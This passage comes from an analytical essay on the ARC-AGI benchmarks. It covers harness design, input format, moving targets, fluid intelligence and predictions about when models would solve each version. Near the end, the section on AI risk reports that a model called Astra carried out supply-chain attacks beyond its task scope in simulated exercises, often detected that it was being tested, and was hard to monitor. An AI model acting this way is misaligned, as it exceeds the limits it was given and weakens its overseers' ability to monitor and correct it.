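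Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, was much more confident that the games exposed a deep limitation. Speaking for himself, he told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate the test, and that a big lab would not manage it with money and computing. He thought such a system probably wouldn't use transformers, or at least wouldn't succeed because of them. OpenAI has not disclosed everything about how it built Astra, but it is a big lab, and it solved the games with a general commercial model. The games evidently exposed a real weakness, but it was less lasting than Donkers thought.

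### Text or pictures?

A narrower objection is that the tests give models an unsuitable form of input. People see a coloured picture, while the foundation's original ARC-AGI-3 harness sent the model each board as text. Some critics argued after the launch that people given the same text would also score zero.

Writing a board out as text obscures its layout. If a 64-by-64 board is written out row by row, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next character, but the cell below it comes at least 64 characters later. A person sees a vertical bar ten cells long at a glance, but in the text those ten cells are spread over a stretch of nearly 600 characters.

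But the launch models could solve some games from text, as Opus 4.6 did on tr87 with the Duke harness. The foundation took this as evidence that the input format was not limiting the models' performance.

That goes a little too far, because a harness can also help a model read the board. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that does this. The models receive the grid as colour numbers, and Schema has them work out which cells form objects, and which properties and relations to track, before they write rules for how the game changes. Human vision does much of the first step automatically. Schema's high scores show that the text contained enough information to play well, but not that it was as easy to use as a picture. The scores also don't show how much this step contributed, because Schema adds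 a good deal else.

Images would not necessarily have helped the early models. Beger and colleagues found that o3 got far fewer grids right from images than from text. By June 2026 this had changed for at least some models, since Tufa Labs credited part of its gains on ARC-AGI-3 to giving its model images of the board. Text has an advantage in games that require exact coordinates.

The input format probably lowered the launch models' scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they scored below 1%. Memory seems to have mattered much more, since ARC Prize found that preserving it was enough to bring Astra close to 100%. The foundation could measure the effect of the format directly by giving the same models both text and pictures, and by asking a group of people to play from rows of numbers.

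### A target that moves

The foundation is open about repeatedly changing the test. It says it measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls this gap a moving target by definition. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation planned to release a new version every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop.

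The foundation usually starts on a new version well before models solve the old one, although critics often describe the new versions as moving the goalposts. It began work on ARC-AGI-2 three years before o3's result and released the ARC-AGI-3 preview when no model was close to solving ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, it was already working on ARC-AGI-4.

The ARC Prize Foundation did not promise that a high score would mean general intelligence. Chollet said it would not for ARC-AGI-1 when o3 did well, and the foundation said the same about ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Accusing the foundation of moving the goalposts would be fairer if it had first said that passing one of these tests was enough to show general intelligence.

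The human tests also constrain the designers, who could otherwise guarantee low scores with puzzles that have no discoverable rule. At least two ordinary people must solve each task, which rules out the worst of these puzzles, but the human studies showed that some of the remaining tasks still defeat most people.

A new version of ARC-AGI is not necessarily as easy for people as the last. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it said that the new puzzles were harder for AI but kept "the same relative ease for humans", which is doubtful because people needed several times as long for them as for the old ones. Chollet and colleagues also had a reason to make the puzzles harder for people. ARC-AGI-1 could not measure the upper range of human ability, because very capable people could solve over 97% of it without much effort. Some of the drop in models' scores therefore came from puzzles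 that were harder for everyone.

### Finding gaps and measuring distance

Kamradt says the foundation makes a falsifiable claim: people can do these problems and AI cannot, so we do not have AGI. Choosing tasks that models fail is a fair way to test this claim, because if AGI means being able to learn anything a person can, one kind of task that people can learn and models can't is enough to show that we don't have it. The argument does require that models fail because they can't do the task, not because the test setup stops them, which is why the dispute over harnesses matters so much.

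Finding such gaps is also useful in practice. OpenAI looked into the harness because of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3, and it found a memory problem that could affect anyone who uses models for long tasks. The foundation also argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models. That is a strong claim, but few other tests can have shown as sharp a change as ARC-AGI-1 did between GPT-4o and the o3 preview.

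Measuring the overall gap between models and people is a different job, and the choice of tasks matters a great deal for it. The foundation can't estimate that gap from only the tasks models do worst on. It would need a broad sample of things people can learn, chosen without regard to how well models do on them. It would also have to decide how to count the many things models do better than people.

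In its paper, the foundation nevertheless says that the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is also meant to help the public sense how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3. Even allowing for the difference between the two versions of the model, these scores cannot both be good measures of how close AI is to people. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects the new kind of task, the bare harness and the severe scoring rule as well as the model's ability.

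A better indication might be how hard it is to find tasks that people can do and AI can't. This is close to Chollet's criterion for general intelligence, which is that nobody can think of such tasks any more. ARC-AGI-1 needed little more than one researcher's collection of puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired eleven game developers and tested 414 candidate games, and the resulting test stayed difficult for models for about half a year. The comparison is rough, because a bigger budget also pays for better-tested games. But if each new test takes more work to build and models solve it sooner, there are probably fewer tasks left that people can do and AI can't.

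### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had said in September it was looking at how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). It described ARC-AGI-3's games as closed-ended by comparison, because each has fixed rules and a set goal.

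Critics may see this as the clearest case yet of a moving target, because AI has recently done things that almost no person could. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Faisal reports the foundation's reply that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, but that inventing the ideas would be a separate ability.

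ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to keep easy for humans. The foundation says on its website that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, but most people never make a scientific discovery, let alone in a 90-minute session at a testing centre. Either the tasks would have to call for small inventions, such as a new tool for an unfamiliar game, or models would have to be compared with exceptional people instead of ordinary ones.

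Scoring could also be harder, because someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good, whereas a grid puzzle has one correct answer and a game has a winning position. Judges who know what models typically produce might mark down typical model ideas as unoriginal, which would also aim the test at models.

The foundation could make the first scores more informative by testing several models on all the candidate tasks and publishing the results before it selects the final set. If the models did about as badly on all the candidates as on the final test, readers would know that the selection had not caused the low score. They would still have to consider how the designers created the candidate tasks.

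## Did the low scores show that models lack fluid intelligence?

A test aimed at the weaknesses of models can still expose a deep one. Sceptics believed that ARC-AGI had done so, and that models scored near zero because they lacked fluid intelligence. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The puzzles and games require fluid intelligence and little else.
2. People solve them without training.
3. The leading models fail them.
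4. So the leading models lack fluid intelligence, or have far less of it than people.
5. Scaling up present methods will not supply it.
6. So present methods will not produce general intelligence.

The first four steps are about the models of the time, while the last two are about what their successors can become. A low score is only weak evidence of a lasting limit, because models could lack fluid intelligence now and still be able to acquire it this way.

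### Who made the argument

The foundation's two founders argued for both claims in 2025. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet thought that just making models bigger was no longer a way to make progress toward intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at a machine-learning conference, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, produces the base models that had done badly on ARC-AGI-1.

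Mike Knoop wrote that "we still need new ideas" in the competition review that ARC Prize (2025) published in December, including a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. He thought machines that adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting innovations were still science fiction. When ARC Prize released its human data for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI," and presented the dataset as evidence.

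By then, neither founder thought that models completely lacked fluid intelligence. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 could adapt to new tasks, an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models". The paper *ARC-AGI-3* also says that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence". The founders' version of step 4 is therefore the weaker claim that models have far less fluid intelligence than people.

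Alberto Romero made the case to a wider audience in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In The Algorithmic Bridge, he asked readers to imagine driving through snow in an unfamiliar part of Ontario and seeing a large shape on the road. The driver can brake or steer around it without knowing whether it is a fallen tree or a dead moose. Romero thought AI was superb at problems like those in its training data but struggled with the rest, and that "we are still quite far from AGI".

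The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a more specific theory of what was missing, namely symbolic world models, which use explicit symbols and rules to describe how things behave. Marcus (2026) says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade.

### Fluid intelligence or memory?

In the foundation's data, participants finished only 42% of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI estimates their average score at 48%. This doesn't support Romero's claim that people reliably score above 90%. It does support a weaker claim, that a typical untrained participant did far better than the launch models did in the official test.

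Model scores depended heavily on the setup. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% officially but 34.2% on the public games as a coding agent with a notebook and a command line. If the same model can do that much better with these tools, its official score did not measure fluid intelligence alone.

Romero's own essay gives a good reason to doubt that the games require little besides fluid intelligence. He cites the foundation's finding that Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and lost later, when it had to build them into a plan. Romero attributes such failures more to memory and planning than to intelligence. He compares them to a test in which numbers flash up on a screen and disappear. People are clever enough to count, but they can't hold many numbers in mind, so chimpanzees beat them. He concludes that getting Sol to 50% is a matter of better software around the model. If so, its score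 of 7.8% greatly understated its fluid intelligence.

Sceptics could reply that memory is part of fluid intelligence. Working memory and fluid intelligence are closely linked in people, and in December 2025 ARC Prize listed memory among the capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 would demand. This reply is fair when a model forgets by itself, but weaker when the harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move. A person would also do badly if someone erased their train of thought after every key press, and nobody would take that as evidence of low intelligence.

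### The model that proved a conjecture and scored 7.8%

Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that every network of points joined by links has a set of loops that together cover each link exactly twice, as long as the network has no link whose removal would cut one part off from another. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces cover each edge twice because every edge borders two faces.

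Nobody had a proof, so Sol could not have retrieved one from its training data. It had to combine ideas in a way that mathematicians had failed to find for about fifty years, which is strong evidence against the view that models only recall ideas and recombine them superficially.

Sceptics answer that excelling only in narrow areas is a sign that a system lacks general ability. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades but can do nothing else. Sceptics would say that if a system with general ability could prove a famous conjecture, it would not get stuck in a game that passers-by can finish.

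The foundation gives a more precise version of this answer. It says a field can be automated if the model has enough knowledge of it and a program can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. Knoop's review had already described early cases of AI producing new scientific knowledge in fields that models know well, so a proof like Sol's is roughly what the foundation would expect. On this view, "jagged intelligence" is a misleading name for the models' mixture of strengths and weaknesses, because the models are strong in the areas they were trained on.

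This account explains the mathematics well, but the contrast between the models' mathematics and their game scores is smaller than it first appeared. With its memory features on, Sol came within about ten points of the average human tester on the public games. A gap of that size is not so strange, even in a model that can prove conjectures.

Sol could also cope with at least one new game outside ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This game is less strange than those in ARC-AGI-3, since the cards have their effects written on them and the first Slay the Spire is well documented. But Sol still had to plan with combinations of cards it had never seen.

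Broader measures of ability also did not jump the way ARC-AGI-3 scores did. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a round-up of reactions to the model's launch, reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as Sol. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Astra raised the record from 163 to 169, which was within the range expected from the existing trend. On ARC-AGI-3, under roughly the same minimal conditions, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

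So either a huge gain in fluid intelligence made little difference to performance on the tasks in those indexes, or the ARC-AGI-3 score rose much more than the underlying ability. The second seems more likely, because the scoring rule turns moderate gains into large increases in the score. But the indexes also test a good deal of knowledge and practised skill, so they might not reflect a real improvement in learning.

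Results on another long game agree better with ARC-AGI-3. Latent Space cites a developer who has models play Pokémon. GPT-5.5 had not finished after 218 hours, while Sol became champion in about 97 and Astra in 18. The three models rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3. This is only suggestive, because Pokémon is a famous game and the times also depend on how fast each model runs. Still, the low ARC-AGI-3 scores may have reflected a real difficulty in learning from a long series of actions and sticking to a plan, which is a narrower weakness than a lack of fluid intelligence.

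### Could present methods supply it?

The answer depends on what counts as a present method. If the term covers only larger base models, the evidence supports the sceptics. Base models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, when reasoning models had nearly solved it. Chollet's remark about a plateau referred to pretraining, and later scores do not refute it.

Many people understood the claim more broadly, as a limit on the approach of pretraining a large language model, training it further to reason, and letting it run longer. Astra is strong evidence against that broader claim. According to Latent Space, Mark Chen of OpenAI described Astra as the result of "years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning, and post-training". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. All three methods existed before 2026.

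However, OpenAI's description is vague, and something important may have changed inside the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Ryan Greenblatt, who built the 2024 harness for GPT-4o, thought that Astra might represent a jump in unseen reasoning and said that a change in architecture might be the cause. If the architecture did change, sceptics could say that models needed a new idea after all.

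The claim that new ideas are needed is very hard to test, because every new model contains some new ideas and companies keep most of them secret. It would be more useful if its supporters said in advance which changes would count as new ideas. Marcus comes closer to this than most, because symbolic world models are at least a definite proposal.

Larger models and more computing power don't fully explain the higher scores either. In a Hacker News discussion that intenex started after Astra's launch, one commenter dismissed the call for new ideas and said that a bigger model with ten times the computing power usually solves ARC tests. Part of Astra's gain, however, came from better memory handling, which also made it cheaper to run, and by July 2026 a model costing four cents per puzzle could solve most of ARC-AGI-2.

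### Predictions and outcomes

People close to the tests made a number of predictions about when models would solve them, or what it would take.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Chollet | o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored 3.0% |
| May 2025 | Chollet and colleagues | More computing would not beat ARC-AGI-2 without new algorithms | A commercial model reached 89.2% in June 2026, but it is unclear how new its methods were |
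| December 2025 | Knoop | Solving ARC-AGI-2 efficiently still depended on science and new ideas | An offline program scored 91.25% a year later, for about 42 cents per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Knoop | ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas | Astra solved it nine months later, but OpenAI has not fully explained how |
| February 2026 | Chollet | Models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Astra did so in about seven months |
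| Before the March 2026 launch | ARC Prize | Even an AI that solved the games might need many more actions than people | Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| After the launch | Lukas Donkers, game designer | A big lab would not saturate ARC-AGI-3 with money and computing | OpenAI saturated it with a general commercial model |
| July 2026 | Romero | ARC-AGI-3 would fall by the end of the year if the trend continued | It fell in September |

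Chollet correctly predicted how an existing model would do on the next test, but predictions of how long the tests would stay difficult tended to be too long. These predictions come from only a handful of people, most of them connected to the foundation.

Chollet's February forecast came with a condition. According to a commenter in the intenex discussion who quotes the post, he wrote that scores would "go up fast" if big labs targeted the benchmark directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2. He evidently did not regard scores near zero as a lasting barrier, and he had not concluded, as some readers did, that the launch scores proved general agents were decades away.

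Another commenter in that discussion was not very surprised by six months instead of twelve, which is reasonable for a single off-the-cuff guess. But Chollet took the difference seriously, and said that Astra's progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

### What the sceptics said after Astra

Chollet's response was mostly about the pace of progress, which he expected to surprise many people. He also thought the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. In the discussion, intenex was ready to call Astra AGI, on the grounds that it had passed the best-known test designed to measure progress towards AGI.

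TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as writing in September that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That was a less definite denial than the one he gave in December 2025, when he answered the question of whether we had AGI with "Not yet" and wrote that new ideas were still needed.

Citing multiple reports, Marcus called Astra "a genuine advance" and said its success on ARC-AGI was impressive but not proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robustly it could build world models. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best where answers can be checked. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

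Marcus felt vindicated by Astra's shorthand notes, which represented the games as symbols and rules. Astra does seem to support his view that such models of the world are useful. It lends less support to the idea that developers must build symbolic machinery into an AI, since ARC Prize describes the notation as something Astra invented while playing. As he says, we know too little about how the system works to settle this.

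The argument soon turned to the word AGI. On September 6, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester. Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing. But it also accused independent critics of shifting the standard from AGI towards superintelligence, and gave Marcus's ten tasks as an example.

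That criticism may be fair for some of the ten tasks, but it doesn't apply to his question about robustness, which researchers could test without asking for anything superhuman. They could give Astra games in which the same move sometimes has different results, or change a rule halfway through, and compare it with ordinary people under the same conditions.

### Do the high scores show that models have it?

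Scores on these games, whether low or high, don't by themselves show whether models have fluid intelligence. Either conclusion would assume that the games require fluid intelligence and little else. A lack of memory can lower a model's score even if the model has fluid intelligence, and practice on similar games can raise its score without improving its fluid intelligence.

The foundation's paper warns that developers may train systems on many synthetic games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, and says that the official leaderboard should discount such gains as far as possible. But the foundation can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't tell whether Astra was trained on thousands of small games with hidden rules or on none. A reader of Romero's essay argued that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because developers always reach such scores by creating large sets of similar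 tasks.

This goes too far, because if practice on other games lets a model learn a hidden game in fewer moves than people, it has gained a skill that carries over to new cases, though it is unclear how widely. Astra's other results are mixed. It finished Pokémon much faster than Sol and solved two of the 68 unsolved mathematical problems in an Epoch AI test, where no earlier model had solved any. But TNW reports that it did worse than Sol on tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A large gain in a fully general ability should have improved its results more evenly.

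Both sides can also explain the scores in a way that no result could contradict. A sceptic can attribute 0.5% to a missing ability and 99.9% to practice, while someone who thinks models have fluid intelligence can blame the harness for the first score and credit intelligence for the second. Both can avoid this by saying beforehand what a given score would mean, and under which conditions.

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reason is that the games are tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can establish a rule for good. When the goal is closed-ended, the game eventually confirms that the player has won. A manager who tries a new way of running a meeting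 has neither advantage, because the outcome depends on people's moods and nobody announces that the meeting has been a success.

Another limit Forrester points to is that Astra loses what it learns in a game when the run ends. A person who learned the game on Monday would play better on Tuesday. ARC-AGI-3 scores only the first run, so it can't measure this difference.

A high score can't prove that a system can learn everything people can, but a single one can refute the claim that no model of this kind will learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Astra's score refutes that claim unless the model had practised on games very close to the hidden ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, which is a reasonable description as long as it is limited to the benchmark.

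### Low scores in the debate on AI risk

People who expect powerful AI soon worry that it could act autonomously in harmful ways. Low ARC-AGI scores seem reassuring, because a system that can't learn a simple game is unlikely to outwit anyone in an unfamiliar situation. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on a forum where people often discuss these risks, compared o3's result with a human average of 60%. By November 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 95.8%.

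The reassurance from low ARC-AGI-3 scores lasted about five months. On all three versions, models began near zero and later came close to the maximum. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With three out of three so far, it gives a 4 in 5 chance that ARC-AGI-4 will follow the same pattern. This estimate is crude, since the fourth test will target a different ability and the rule ignores how long the rise might take. But it suggests that a first score near zero should do little to change forecasts for the next few years.

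A low score in a minimal harness is also a poor estimate of the most a user could get a model to do. People who deploy agents give them memory, files and the ability to run code, and so would anyone who wanted to misuse them. An assessment of danger should be based on the best result anyone can get from a model.

A model also doesn't need general intelligence to do serious harm. Breaking into computer systems meets both of the foundation's conditions for automation, because models are trained on a great deal of text about software and a program can check whether an attack worked. A model could therefore become dangerous at hacking while remaining poor at unfamiliar games. In OpenAI's case, the two abilities rose together. In July, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and between 5.5% and 11.5% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software. In September, Astra scored close to 100% on both. Two models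 are too few to establish a link, but any reassurance from Sol's low scores would have lasted only about two months.

Astra also gave safety researchers new reasons for concern. According to Latent Space, the UK institute found that Astra went beyond the scope of its task in simulated exercises by carrying out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on. Astra often detected that the exercise was a simulation. It is also harder to monitor because it can do more without writing out its reasoning. Marcus doubts that Astra is AGI but worries that models are becoming more capable while being monitored less.

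The high scores don't prove that models have fluid intelligence either. An agent that plays deterministic games perfectly might still fail at a long task in which people react to what it does.

The best evidence for a limit came from 2020 to 2024, when base models grew enormously but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved. That four-year trend was much more informative than one low score, and it correctly indicated that larger base models would not be enough. But it gave little indication of how soon another method would work. Developers then began training models to reason, and within months o3 had passed 75%.
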